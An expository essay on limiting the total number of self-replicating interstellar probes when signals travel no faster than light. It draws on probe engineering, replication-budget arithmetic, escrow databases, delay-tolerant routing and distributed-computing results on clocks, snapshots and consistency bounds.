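# Limiting the total number of self-replicating probes in a galaxy when no signal outruns light

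## Self-replicating probes and what a total limit asks of them

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Nobody has built one yet. Such a spacecraft is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of machine reproduction before his death in 1957. In his scheme, a machine carries a coded description of itself. It follows the description to assemble a new machine, then copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

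A civilization that wanted to visit every star in the Galaxy with ordinary probes would have to build every one of them. With self-replicating probes, it would only have to build the first, and the probes would build the rest. But self-replication also makes their number hard to limit. Suppose the builders want a fixed limit of, say, a million probes. The probes will be scattered over hundreds or thousands of light-years, each able to build more, and news of what one has built will reach the others no faster than light.

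### How a probe would copy itself and spread

Robert Freitas produced the first detailed engineering sketch of a self-replicating probe in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He started from Project Daedalus, a British study of a fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's star, and enlarged the craft so that it could stop at its target and reproduce there. The ship would weigh about 10.7 million tons at launch, nearly all of it fuel, and cruise at about 12 per cent of the speed of light, reaching Barnard's star in roughly fifty years. On arrival it would go into orbit around a small moon of a gas giant and land a 443-ton package called SEED, a miniature industry of miners, refineries, fabricators and computers.

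Before starting on a new ship, SEED spends its first 500 years enlarging itself, with machines making more machines, until it is a factory of about 346,000 tons. At the growth rate Freitas assumed, its mass doubles roughly every 52 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to build one new ship with a new SEED aboard. A generation therefore lasts about a thousand years, plus the flight. If SEED stayed at its original size, building the ship would take 390,000 years. The factory could go on producing a ship every 500 years, and Freitas thought that good error correction might extend its life to 5,000 years, enough for nine offspring. Raw material is hardly a constraint, since one moon 100 kilometres across holds enough for about 40,000 ships.

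Each new ship leaves for a nearby star and the cycle starts again. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* quotes the physicist Frank Tipler, who wrote that this would continue "until the probes had covered all the stars of the Galaxy". How long that takes depends on the probes' cruising speed and the length of each stopover. Freitas put it at about ten million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) collects estimates from 4 million to 300 million years, the highest of which is Tipler's. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) gives a wider range, from 150,000 years for ships close to the speed of light to 2 billion years, less than half the age of the Earth, for probes as slow as Voyager.

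The number of probes would also be large. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, estimated in 2022 that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed and stopping only a few years at each star would fill the Galaxy in about a million years. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) reports that this would take 24 generations and produce 424 billion probes, or about four for every star on Wiley's round figure of 100 billion stars. A short calculation gives the same total if every probe builds three others for 24 generations. Two thirds of those probes belong to the last generation. Stopping one generation sooner would have left 141 billion probes, and stopping one generation later 1.27 trillion, so a limit that takes effect one generation late would allow about three times as many probes as intended.

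### Why anyone wants a limit

The debate over limiting self-replicating probes grew out of a debate about whether aliens exist. Tipler argued in 1980 that a technological civilization would eventually launch such probes, that they would be everywhere by now, and that since none are here, no such civilization exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilization would never build them. As Wiley summarizes their reasoning, a copying error might one day produce probes that attack the home world or escape any limit their makers had set on reproduction, and these could turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they had in mind exponential growth that would take two million years to do this, starting from a single probe.

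Tipler had already replied in the 1980 paper. According to Wiley, Tipler conceded the danger of mutation but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for it and build in restrictions so deep that a faulty copy never works at all. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. This is a short number computed from the design data, and it no longer matches if the data change. Wiley thinks the remaining risk is small.

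The exchange mixes two dangers, copying errors and unlimited replication. A checksum catches copies that differ from the original, but it does not limit perfect copies of a probe that has no instruction to stop. The two-million-year figure requires only unchecked doubling, not mutation. Tipler's general point that designers can build in restrictions ought to apply to numbers as well as to errors, but someone still has to specify the limit and how a probe a thousand light-years from home can tell whether it has been reached.

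Others have proposed building probes but limiting their spread or replication. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters on Tipler's argument in Physics Today (March 1982), the physicist Gregory Benford argued that a wise society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home, roughly a thousand light-years, so that they could not use up the whole Galaxy's resources. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) supposes that builders would give their probes only as much capacity to replicate as was useful to the builders. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that the AI systems running such a programme would keep replication slow and open to audit. Surf Wiki's *Self-replicating spacecraft* mentions a physical limit, in which probes depend on plutonium for heat and have no program for making more of it. This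 limit looks poor for a design as slow as Freitas's, because plutonium-238, the usual heat source in spacecraft, loses half its output every 88 years and would be nearly spent before the first offspring left.

Trusting everyone to abstain is a weak safeguard, since one launch is enough to defeat it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-spreading fronts of any kind with three quantities: how often a galaxy produces one, how fast it moves, and how early in cosmic history they can begin. If fronts move at a tenth of light speed and can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, more than about one launch per million galaxies would fill half the Universe by today.

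Researchers disagree about whether self-replicating probes can be built. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, treats self-replication as a near-term human capability. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points to furnace linings, semiconductors and ageing as obstacles that nobody has worked through.

### Copies ever built, copies alive, copies nearby

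"No more than a million probes" can mean at least three things. It can limit how many probes anyone ever builds, how many exist at a given moment, or how many occupy a given region. Discussions of runaway probes easily switch between these meanings. Surf Wiki, for instance, gives two sample limits, five probes per cubic parsec and ten million within a century. The first limits density, so the total it allows grows with the volume explored. The second, if the allowance renews each century, would permit a trillion probes over the ten million years that Freitas gave for exploring the Galaxy.

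A regional limit has the advantage that probes can check it locally. The physicist Gerard O'Neill imagined a version in 1981, which Surf Wiki also recounts. Each of his Replicators switches on a beacon when it reaches a star, looks for beacons around the neighbouring stars, and sends a copy only where it finds none. The signals travel a few light-years at most. Two probes might still choose the same empty star at the same time. The total would also be roughly the number of stars within reach, which may be far more than the builders want.

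Limiting the number alive is hard because somebody has to find out which probes have died, and across interstellar distances a dead probe looks the same as a silent one. "Alive now" is also ambiguous, because in relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. If a probe passes a planet at a tenth of light speed, "now" at a site 1,000 light-years along the probe's path differs by about a century between the probe's frame of reference and the planet's.

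The number of probes ever built avoids both problems. It never falls, and a dead probe still counts, so nobody needs to confirm the death. All observers who eventually see the whole history will agree on the number. A limit on this total also limits the number of probes alive and the number in any one region, since neither can exceed the number built. Limiting either of those does not limit the total. If 1,000 probes are each replaced every 5,000 years, the population stays at 1,000, but maintaining it for ten million years requires two million builds, each of which could introduce a copying error.

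From here on, "the cap" mainly means B, the largest number of probes that may ever be built, including the first. This cap is the easiest to define but rather harsh in practice. A probe destroyed by a dust grain on its way to a star still counts toward the total, and so does its replacement. Freitas considered letting an ageing factory send its last ship back to its own site to land and rebuild the factory. That ship would also count toward B.

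### Two demands, and the time signals take

Any scheme for enforcing the cap must meet two requirements. First, the number of probes built must never exceed B, no matter which messages are lost or what order events happen in. Second, while the total is below B, a probe with a suitable site should be able to build without needless waiting. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). A scheme could easily meet the first requirement alone by never letting probes build, or the second alone by letting them build at every chance.

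Building a probe too many is worse than blocking a build that the limit would have allowed. A blocked build causes a delay of some centuries or leaves some stars unvisited, and the builders may be able to make up for it later. An extra probe is permanent, and if it also carries permission to build, it may become the ancestor of many more. The builders can't count on destroying it afterwards, because Kipping cites a 2019 study by Forgan which found that predator probes, sent out to destroy their own kind, generally make little difference to the population.

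The two demands conflict because of signal delay. The table compares the travel time of a radio or laser signal with the 500 years that Freitas's finished factory takes to build one ship.

| Distance | One-way signal | Question and answer | Building periods that pass before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 10 years | 20 years | 0.04 |
| 1,000 light-years | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 4 |
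| 100,000 light-years (about the width of the Galaxy) | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 400 |

Between neighbouring stars, a factory would lose almost no time by asking permission before it builds. At 1,000 light-years, it could build four ships between asking and hearing back. Across the whole Galaxy, the answer would take forty times as long to arrive as the longest life Freitas allowed a factory. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' 2022 article proposed making replication depend on a signal from the people who sent the probes, and called this one of the simplest and most secure controls. That may be true close to home. Farther out, waiting for permission would take longer than the work itself unless the senders issued permissions well before they were needed, which would amount to handing out a budget.

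Keeping the mission small would avoid the delay, but small missions have less use for self-replication. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) calculated how many stars each kind of probe could report on in a given time. Replicating probes overtook ordinary probes that each visit one star when the mission reached about 1,000 stars and 100 light-years. They clearly outperformed ordinary probes that each tour many stars only beyond about a million stars and 1,000 light-years. Self-replication is therefore most useful at distances where a signal's round trip takes longer than a probe needs to build a copy of itself.

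Two families of scheme try to satisfy both demands under these conditions. In one, the first probe leaves home with a replication budget of B − 1, the number of further probes that it and all its descendants may build. For each child, a probe subtracts one unit from its budget and passes on a share of the remainder, so it needs to store only its own share. The budget has to sit outside the coded description, which every child receives whole; otherwise each child would inherit the full amount. In the other family, probes exchange signals to keep a running count of everything built, or to agree on which probe builds next, and a probe starts work only when the count or the agreement allows it. Ellery's 2022 proposal to cap replication cycles, described in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, is closer to a generation counter, which limits the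 depth of a family tree. No published probe design seems to carry an explicit budget of copies. Valdes and Freitas came nearest, with a design that fixed the number of offspring and generations, and therefore the total, and gave each daughter probe a parcel of stars to divide among its own daughters. Most of the evidence about how either family behaves comes from databases, communication networks that must tolerate long interruptions, and biology.

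## Splitting a fixed replication budget among offspring

A probe with a replication budget of at least one unit may spend one unit to build a child. If the budget was b units, the probe then divides the remaining b − 1 between the child and itself in whatever proportion its makers chose. A probe with no units stops building.

### Why the total cannot pass the cap

The number of probes built so far plus the total number of units they hold always equals B. At launch there is one probe with B − 1 units, so the sum is B. When a probe with b units builds a child, it uses one unit, gives the child c of the remaining b − 1, and keeps b − 1 − c. Each build therefore adds one probe and removes one unit, which leaves the sum unchanged. Since no probe can hold fewer than zero units, the number of probes can never exceed B.

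The proof holds for any value of c, so a poor division can waste the budget but cannot push the total above the cap. Each build changes only the shares of the parent and child, so events elsewhere don't matter. Two probes a thousand light-years apart can build in either order, even if observers disagree about which built first, and the sum will be the same. Parent and child never need to exchange another message after the handoff.

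The proof assumes that units move without multiplying, so the parent has to deduct the child's units from its own share before writing them into the child. If a fault interrupts the handoff, some units are then lost, whereas in the opposite order both probes might keep them. An accident that destroys a probe also destroys its units, which leaves the final total below B.

The table shows how a cap of 16 is used up when every probe divides its remaining units equally. A doubling is a round in which every probe that still has units builds one child.

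| Doublings completed | Probes | Units held by each | Unspent units in all | Probes plus unspent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A probe with b units accounts for b + 1 places under the cap, one for itself and b for its descendants. Each equal division halves that figure, for example from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, when the probe has only its own place left. A cap of 2^k therefore takes k doublings to reach. A cap of 100 billion (10^11), about one probe for every star in the Galaxy, takes 37 doublings, since 36 produce at most 69 billion probes and 37 could produce 137 billion. No other way of dividing the budget is faster, because the number of probes can at most double each time every probe builds one child.

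Real probes would not build in step, but the sum would still be B even if some finished all their building before others began.

### Counting generations instead

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes a more fully engineered limit, but it is a limit on the number of generations. Ellery modelled it on telomeres, the repetitive DNA that caps the ends of chromosomes. A human cell loses 50 to 200 DNA letters from these caps each time it divides, and after about 50 divisions they are too short for it to divide again. Biologists call this the Hayflick limit.

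Ellery's machine stores its design in magnetic core memory, a grid of tiny magnetised rings. A tail of blank memory cells leads into the grid, with one cell for each permitted generation. To replicate, the parent first physically removes one cell from its own tail. A second counter then sets how many offspring this generation will have, normally two. The parent assembles blank memory for the child, with a tail the same length as its own shortened one, and then copies the design into that memory.

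Shortening the parent's tail departs from biology. A dividing cell ceases to exist when it becomes two daughters, but a parent machine survives and could otherwise keep building indefinitely. Ellery prefers removing a cell from the tail to lowering a stored number because the physical change is more robust.

Each machine survives the generation and produces r offspring, so the population multiplies by 1 + r each generation and reaches P = (1 + r)^i after i generations. With r = 2, 13 generations give 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines, close to the 1.5 million in Ellery's example. Reaching the same population would take 20 or 21 generations with r = 1 and a little over ten with r = 3.

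Ellery's total of 424 billion after 24 generations is the sum of all the powers of 3 from 3^0 to 3^24, whereas this formula gives 3^24, or 282 billion. The sum is correct only if each machine builds three offspring once and then stops. In Ellery's scheme parents keep building, and the earliest ones produce 48 offspring each, so each generation's population already includes all the earlier machines, and adding the populations together counts those machines repeatedly.

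The discrepancy is less than a factor of two, but a change in r has a far larger effect. If each machine built three offspring per generation instead of the intended two, the total after 24 generations would be 4^24, or 281 trillion, about 1,000 times the intended number. Even a tail that worked perfectly would not prevent this, because it limits only the number of generations. Ellery recognizes this weakness and compares a failure of the second counter to cancer. Under a budget, a third child uses one unit like any other child, so the family uses up its share sooner and the total stays at B.

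The two schemes are the same when a machine removes a cell for every child, so that r = 1. A tail of k cells then permits 2^k machines. When a machine with k cells builds a child, both are left with k − 1 cells and half the original allowance, so the budget is divided equally. A tail of 37 removable cells could enforce a cap of 137 billion probes without any arithmetic, and Ellery judges the one-offspring version of the counter reliable. However, the cap would have to be a power of two, and every division would have to be equal.

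### Escrow and the Bounded Counter

Database engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Many users draw on one number, such as the stock of a product, which must not fall below zero. The traditional safeguard is to lock the record during each transaction, which makes everyone else wait. In 1986, O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* proposed locking only the quantity that the transaction might need. The name comes from banking, where an escrow account holds part of a balance for a particular purpose.

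Suppose a warehouse has 100 items and an order sets aside 50. Until that order succeeds or fails, the final stock could be 50 or 100, so the database stores both. It approves another order only if the lowest possible stock would still meet that order's conditions. In O'Neil's example, the database rejects a second order for 50 items that requires at least 20 to remain, because the stock might then be zero. It approves an order for 20 that requires at least 30 to remain. A cancelled order returns its whole quantity to stock, and an order that uses less than it set aside returns the rest.

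O'Neil argued that the method suits unreliable communications especially well. A corporation closing a deal on several continents would move the necessary funds into a special account and carry on with its usual business, rather than freeze its entire bank account until every office had reported. If a hurricane or a revolution then cut off one of the offices, only the money in the special account would be left unsettled.

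In O'Neil's basic design, one database still keeps the master number, and the reservations are temporary. Later researchers moved the reserved quantities to separate sites. In *High Throughput Escrow Algorithms for Replicated Databases* (1992), Krishnakumar and Bernstein extended escrow to databases that keep copies of their data in several places. In *The Demarcation Protocol* (1994), Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina set safe limits, which they compared to lines drawn in the sand.

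The Bounded Counter is the closest of these designs to a probe's budget. Balegas, Serra and colleagues designed it for companies with data centres on different continents, each holding its own copy, or replica, of a shared counter (*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, 2015). The gap between the counter's value and its limit is converted into rights, each of which allows one replica to subtract 1. A counter at 40 that must not fall below 10 therefore has 30 rights. A replica with enough rights can subtract immediately without consulting the others, and it can also transfer rights to another replica.

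The bookkeeping consists of a table R and a list U. The diagonal entry R[i][i] is the number of rights that replica i has created, by adding to the counter. R[i][j] is the number it has transferred to replica j, and U[i] is the number it has spent. The rights that replica i still holds are therefore

R[i][i] + (all transfers to i) − (all transfers from i) − U[i].

Balegas and colleagues give an example with three replicas and a lower limit of 10. The last column applies the formula to each row.

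| Replica | Row of R: r0, r1, r2 | Spent (U) | Rights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | 30, 10, 10 | 5 | 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 |
| r1 | 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 + 10 − 4 = 7 |
| r2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Replica r0 began with all 30 rights and gave 10 to each of the other replicas. Replica r1 later added 1 to the counter, which created one more right. The replicas have used 11 of these 31 rights, so 20 remain. The counter's value is 10 + 31 − 11 = 30, which is also 20 above the limit of 10.

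News of these changes travels slowly between replicas, so each one usually works from an outdated table. The limit still holds because only replica i writes in row i, which means its record of the rights it has used and given away is always complete. Its estimate of its own rights can omit only transfers from other replicas whose news has not yet arrived, so the estimate may be too low but never too high.

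Balegas and colleagues tested the Bounded Counter on three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. They set a counter to 6,000 and had many clients subtract from it at once. An ordinary replicated counter, where each client checked the value before subtracting, overshot the limit, and by a larger amount when there were more clients. The Bounded Counter never overshot it, and nearly all of its operations were fast. The slow ones occurred when a replica had to obtain more rights from elsewhere, which happened more often as the counter neared its limit.

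A replication budget is a simplified Bounded Counter. The first probe's B − 1 units are its rights, and no probe ever creates more. A handoff corresponds to a transfer of rights, and a build to a subtraction. A probe receives units only once, at birth, so it can store a single number instead of the full table, which has one row and one column for each holder. That table would have nine entries for three data centres and a trillion for a million probes. Balegas and colleagues also describe smaller versions, but even those store several numbers for every replica.

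A poor initial division of the budget hardly matters in a data centre, but it matters much more for probes, because a probe that ran short might wait decades or millennia for more units. *Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the Bounded Counter with a national health budget that gives each pharmacy and hospital a share in advance. A pharmacy spends from its own share without asking anyone and can donate part of it to another pharmacy. It has to coordinate with the others only when its share is too small for a purchase. Shapiro and colleagues call this case rare, and in a cloud database the coordination takes a fraction of a second.

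### Halving the copies of a message

A version of this problem arises in some radio networks, where the division has to be right the first time. The nodes may be phones, buses or tracking collars on zebras, and usually no complete path connects sender and receiver. A node carries a message until it comes within range of another node, then passes on a copy. In the simplest method, epidemic routing, every node copies the message to every node it meets. This delivers the message quickly, but the copies can swamp the network.

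Feng and Chin (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Routing Protocols for Delay Tolerant Networks*, report that the first epidemic protocol used a hop count to limit flooding. Like Ellery's tail, a hop count limits depth, so the number of copies still depends on how many nodes each carrier meets. Feng and Chin list a limit on the number of copies as a separate remedy.

Spyropoulos, Psounis and Raghavendra (2008), in *Efficient Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Networks*, analysed Spray and Wait, a protocol with such a limit. The sender starts with the right to L copies. In the binary version, a node with the right to n copies that meets a node with none hands over the right to half of them and keeps the rest. A node down to one copy stops sharing and waits until it meets the receiver. The arithmetic is the same as for the equally divided budget, with L in place of B and n in place of b +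 1.

The halvings occur when nodes happen to meet, so the copies can be distributed in many ways between the start, when one node holds all L, and the end, when L nodes hold one each. In *Modelling the Delay Distribution of Binary Spray and Wait Routing Protocol*, Diana and Lochin (2011) counted 36 patterns for L = 16, all totalling 16 copies, such as one node with 8 copies and two nodes with 4 each.

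Spyropoulos and colleagues compared halving with source spraying, in which the sender keeps all the rights and gives single copies to the nodes it meets. They proved that halving distributes all the copies in the shortest expected time if all nodes move independently and in statistically the same way. In their proof, a node is active if it has more than one copy to give, and the more active nodes there are, the sooner one of them meets a node without a copy. Any rule for dividing copies can be drawn as a branching tree, with the sender at the root and single copies at the tips. The balanced tree, in which every branch splits evenly, has the most active nodes at each stage.

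Simulations showed that a small number of copies can work well. With 30 nodes, binary Spray and Wait took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to deliver a message as the best possible scheme, and it made only a handful of transmissions. In a test with 100 nodes that roamed the whole area, it made far fewer transmissions than flooding. It was also faster when traffic was heavy, because flooding congested the network.

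The results were worse when nodes stayed near home. In simulations where each node wandered in small random steps, all the copies ended up near the sender and took a long time to leave the area. Spyropoulos and colleagues noted that more copies would not have helped, because nodes met new partners so slowly that spraying would have become the bottleneck. In another set of simulations, most nodes kept to small communities and a few travelled widely. Delivery then depended mostly on the copies carried by the travellers.

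Diana and Lochin found an even stronger effect in a network of 20 nodes, each of which could meet only two to eight of the others. With four copies of each message, 18 per cent of messages arrived, and with eight copies, 57 per cent did. All copies of the other messages ended up with nodes that would never meet the receiver.

These findings apply only partly to probes, because a replication budget, unlike a message, has no destination. Most importantly for probes, the proof that halving is the best choice assumes that every holder has the same chance of meeting somebody new, which for probes would mean the same chance of finding a usable site. That may be roughly true for the first few generations, but it fails later, because a probe surrounded by occupied stars is much less likely to find a site than one at the edge of the explored region.

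### Equal shares, unequal shares and stranded units

A unit is stranded when it belongs to a working probe that cannot use it. The probe may have reached a star with no suitable moon or asteroid, its factory may have worn out, or every star within range may already have a probe. The cap still holds, but the mission is smaller than its makers planned. The rule for dividing the budget affects both how much of it is stranded and how long it takes to use up. The table gives the number of rounds that four rules need if nothing goes wrong. In each round, every probe with units builds one child.

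| Rule for the units left after paying for the child | Rounds for 16 probes | Rounds for a million probes | Who holds the unspent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 4 | 20 | All probes, about equally |
| Two thirds to one probe, one third to the other | 6 | 33 | All probes, unequally |
| Parent keeps everything | 15 | 999,999 | The first probe |
| Child gets everything | 15 | 999,999 | The newest probe |

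A moderately unequal division adds little time, but extreme divisions are unworkable for a large mission. For example, a parent that keeps the whole budget has to build every other probe itself, one after another. At Freitas's building rate, a million probes would take 500 million years, and his limit of nine offspring per factory would end the mission at ten probes.

Keeping the units with the parent has one advantage when some destinations are barren. Suppose one star in ten has nothing to build with, a probe that lands there is stuck, and every other site can support as many builds as its share allows. If the parent keeps everything, a barren star strands no units, because the child arrived with none. If the child gets everything, the first barren star strands the whole remaining budget, after ten builds on average.

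Equal halves do surprisingly badly here. Let E(k) be the expected number of probes from a working site that starts with 2^k places under the cap, its own included. After one build the parent has 2^(k−1) places left and so does the child. The child has a 0.9 chance of being able to use them and a 0.1 chance of remaining a single stranded probe. This gives

E(k) = 1.9 × E(k − 1) + 0.1, with E(0) = 1.

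For a cap of 16, the expected total is 14.4 probes, or 90 per cent of the cap. This falls to 40 per cent for a cap of about a million and 17 per cent for a cap of 137 billion. The losses add up because each unit of the budget is typically passed from parent to child many times before a probe uses it. With the largest cap, the average unit would be passed on about 18 times, with a one-in-ten risk of being lost each time.

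Worn-out factories also strand units, because a probe that always keeps half of its remaining budget still has some left after building its last child. With Freitas's nine offspring per probe, the loss is small. About 3 per cent of a budget for 137 billion probes remains unused, even if every site is usable. If each probe can build only two children, the same rule produces about 102 million probes and leaves more than 99.9 per cent of the budget unused.

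To avoid leftover units, each probe should divide its budget according to the number of children it is expected to build. A probe with b units that is expected to build two children should use two units to build them, give each child half of the remaining b − 2, and keep nothing. No units are then left over at the end, and 36 generations are enough for 100 billion probes. The method depends on a correct forecast, because if the factory fails after one child, the second child's units stay behind with it.

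The largest mismatch arises because repeated doubling multiplies the number of probes exponentially, while the number of stars within reach grows only with the cube of the distance. If every child flies ten light-years and each star gets one probe, 16 doublings would produce 65,536 probes, none of them more than 160 light-years from home. Near the Sun there is roughly one star per 250 cubic light-years, so a sphere of that radius contains about 69,000 stars and would be almost full. The next doubling would need about 131,000 stars but could reach only about 82,000. With a cap of 100 billion, each of the 65,536 probes would still hold about 1.5 million units of the budget, and most of those in the interior would have no empty star nearby. They could send ships past the occupied stars, but over longer and longer distances.

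This is much the same problem that random-walking nodes had in the Spray and Wait simulations, where adding copies did not solve it, and adding units would not solve it here. The budget has to move outward with the frontier. A parent could divide its units according to how many empty stars it and the child can each expect to reach, so that a child heading into unexplored space gets nearly all of them and a child filling a gap behind the frontier gets few or none. Valdes and Freitas's plan to give each daughter probe a parcel of stars follows the same logic, and the parcel could determine the size of the daughter's share. With an astronomical survey done before launch, the parent could exclude stars that seem unlikely to have usable material.

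A parent could also guard against barren sites by withholding part of the child's share until the child reports from its destination. The wait would be short between neighbouring stars, but the parent would have to send the withheld units by radio, so the scheme would no longer work without messages.

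## Counting probes across light-years

The makers could program probes to report each copy by radio and to stop copying once the reported total reaches a limit, instead of handing out a budget. Surf Wiki's two sample limits, five probes per cubic parsec and ten million within a century, would both work this way.

### Who sends, who adds up and who stops

The proposal leaves the details open. Each probe would have to announce every copy it builds, with a serial number so that receivers don't count the same copy twice when the news arrives by two routes. Every probe could keep its own tally of these announcements, or a single station, most naturally the home world, could keep one for all of them and broadcast an order to halt. Either way, each probe would have to stop itself, because nothing else would be close enough to force it to.

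In this scheme, a lost or delayed announcement leaves the tally too low, so probes may build past the limit. In a Bounded Counter, by contrast, a late message only makes a replica stop early.

Probes can enforce the density limit of five per cubic parsec using only local information. A ball with a volume of one cubic parsec has a radius of about two light-years, so a signal from anywhere inside reaches a probe at the centre within about two years. Two probes might each count four in their neighbourhood and each start building a fifth. But Freitas's factory takes 500 years to build a ship, so if both probes announce their plans at the start, the one with the higher serial number has plenty of time to drop out. However, the limit is too high to constrain a mission that sends one probe to each star. Near the Sun there is one star per 250 cubic light-years, so five probes per cubic parsec is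 about 36 per star.

The limit of ten million within a century has the opposite problem. A signal travels a hundred light-years in that time, and a sphere of that radius contains only about 17,000 stars. Unless each star had some 600 probes around it, most of the ten million would be too far away for their announcements to arrive in time.

### Whose "now"?

A probe cannot know the current galaxy-wide total, which, like a count of living probes, also depends on whose "now" is used. Two observers who pass each other at speed v disagree by roughly vx/c² about the time of an event at distance x along their line of motion, where c is the speed of light. For a planet and a probe cruising past it at a tenth of light speed, the disagreement reaches 10,000 years at 100,000 light-years, long enough for a factory to build 20 ships.

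In practice this is a minor difficulty. Stars in the Galaxy move past one another at up to a few hundred kilometres per second, about a thousandth of light speed, so probes parked at stars would disagree about which events are simultaneous by only about a century across the Galaxy's width. The makers could remove this disagreement by choosing one frame, such as the home star's, and having every probe convert its clock readings to that frame. Lamport's method for synchronizing clocks, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), assumes Newtonian time, but in a footnote he has the machines translate their readings into an arbitrarily chosen time coordinate where motion or gravity matters. According to *Concurrent computing machines and physical space-time*, machines have to construct simultaneity in any case, by exchanging light signals.

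In an agreed reference frame, the number of probes built by the year 50,000 has one definite value, but a probe still can't learn it that year.

### What a probe can count

Lamport's paper opens with an airline that should grant a reservation if the customer asks before the flight is full. A probe that may build only while the total is below a limit faces the same problem, and Lamport showed that "before" needs a definition when the parties are far apart. In his definition, one event happened before another if both took place on the same machine in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. Two probes that each start a copy before hearing from the other have therefore built concurrently, and they cannot determine which was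 first by exchanging messages.

As Lamport noted, the definition closely follows special relativity, except that in relativity every signal that could have been sent counts, while Lamport counted only those that machines did send. In relativity, the events that could have sent a signal to a given place and time make up its past light cone. The computer scientist Friedemann Mattern developed the comparison with light cones further in the late 1980s. In *Light Cone Consistency*, Landers and Kramer (2026) argue that distance forces concurrency, since two observers far enough apart will each act before the other's message arrives. They also argue that no observer's light cone contains a single order for such events. A system that needs a single order has to create it at some chosen point and route everybody through that point.

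A probe can therefore count the builds in its past light cone. All observers agree on which builds these are, and the count can only grow. It is a lower bound on the total, because the total at that moment in any reference frame includes all of these builds and probably others.

Probes could get a fuller count by cooperating on a snapshot. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. Several photographers have to take pictures at slightly different moments and combine them into something meaningful, while the birds keep moving. To show what can go wrong, they described two machines that pass a single token back and forth. If the first machine records its state before sending the token, and the channel between the machines is recorded just after, the combined record contains two tokens.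 If the channel is recorded before the token is sent and the first machine's state just after, the combined record contains none.

The snapshot method uses a special message called a marker. The machine that starts the snapshot records its own state and sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels, ahead of any other message. A machine that receives its first marker records its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends out markers in the same way. It also records the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels after it recorded its state and before that channel's marker arrives. When markers have arrived on all channels, every token appears exactly once in the combined records.

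The method assumes that channels lose no messages and deliver them in the order sent. A ship sent between stars breaks the second assumption, because a marker sent later by laser would overtake it. A snapshot of the probes present at each star could then miss ships in flight. A safer method is for each parent to record how many copies it has built, wherever they are now, though the record must survive the loss of the parent.

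The combined record may describe a state that never occurred. But Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through that state on the way from its state at the start of the snapshot to its state at the end. Snapshots can therefore reliably detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true. "At least a million probes have been built" is a stable property because the number ever built never falls.

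A snapshot can prove that it is too late for a probe to build, but it can't prove that building is still safe unless all probes stop building in the meantime. If the snapshot shows a million builds, there have been at least a million by the time it ends. If it shows fewer, the total was below a million when the snapshot began but may have passed a million since. Across the Galaxy, sending out the markers and collecting the records would take about 200,000 years.

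### How long a correct answer takes

A cleverer procedure can't remove the delay. *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* (Attiya and Welch, 1994) examines how quickly machines can give correct answers when they share data through messages that each take up to a time d to arrive. The weaker of its two standards of correctness, sequential consistency, requires only that all the answers fit some single order of operations that keeps each machine's own operations in sequence.

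One of their bounds limits the combined time for a write and a read. Suppose one place remains under the cap and either of two probes could fill it. Each posts a notice that it is building, then checks for a notice from the other. If the two steps together take less than d, neither notice can arrive in time, so both probes find nothing and both build. But in any single order of the four steps, the probe that checks last does so after both notices are posted and should find the other's. The worst-case times for a write and a read must therefore add up to at least d. *PRAM* (Sandberg and Lipton, 1988) contains an earlier version of this result, and Attiya and Welch made its timing assumptions precise.

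The bound holds even if all clocks are perfectly synchronized. It is also exact, because Attiya and Welch describe one method in which reading is instantaneous and writing takes d, and another in which writing is instantaneous and reading takes d. A probe could post its notice, wait d years and then consult its own records, or it could post without waiting and instead wait d years before each reading.

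A second bound is that removing an item from a shared queue must take at least d in the worst case, since otherwise two machines can each receive the same item. If the items are permits to build, two probes would build on one permit. Attiya and Welch add that their results extend easily to Fetch&Add, which reads a shared number and raises it in a single step. A probe would need to do this to a galaxy-wide tally before each build.

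The stricter standard, linearizability, also requires answers to respect the real-time order of operations that do not overlap. When clocks are imperfect and message delays vary by up to u, a read takes at least u/4 and a write at least u/2. Light takes a predictable time to travel between stars, so the variation u in probes' message delays would come mostly from relay stations, and the maximum delay d matters far more.

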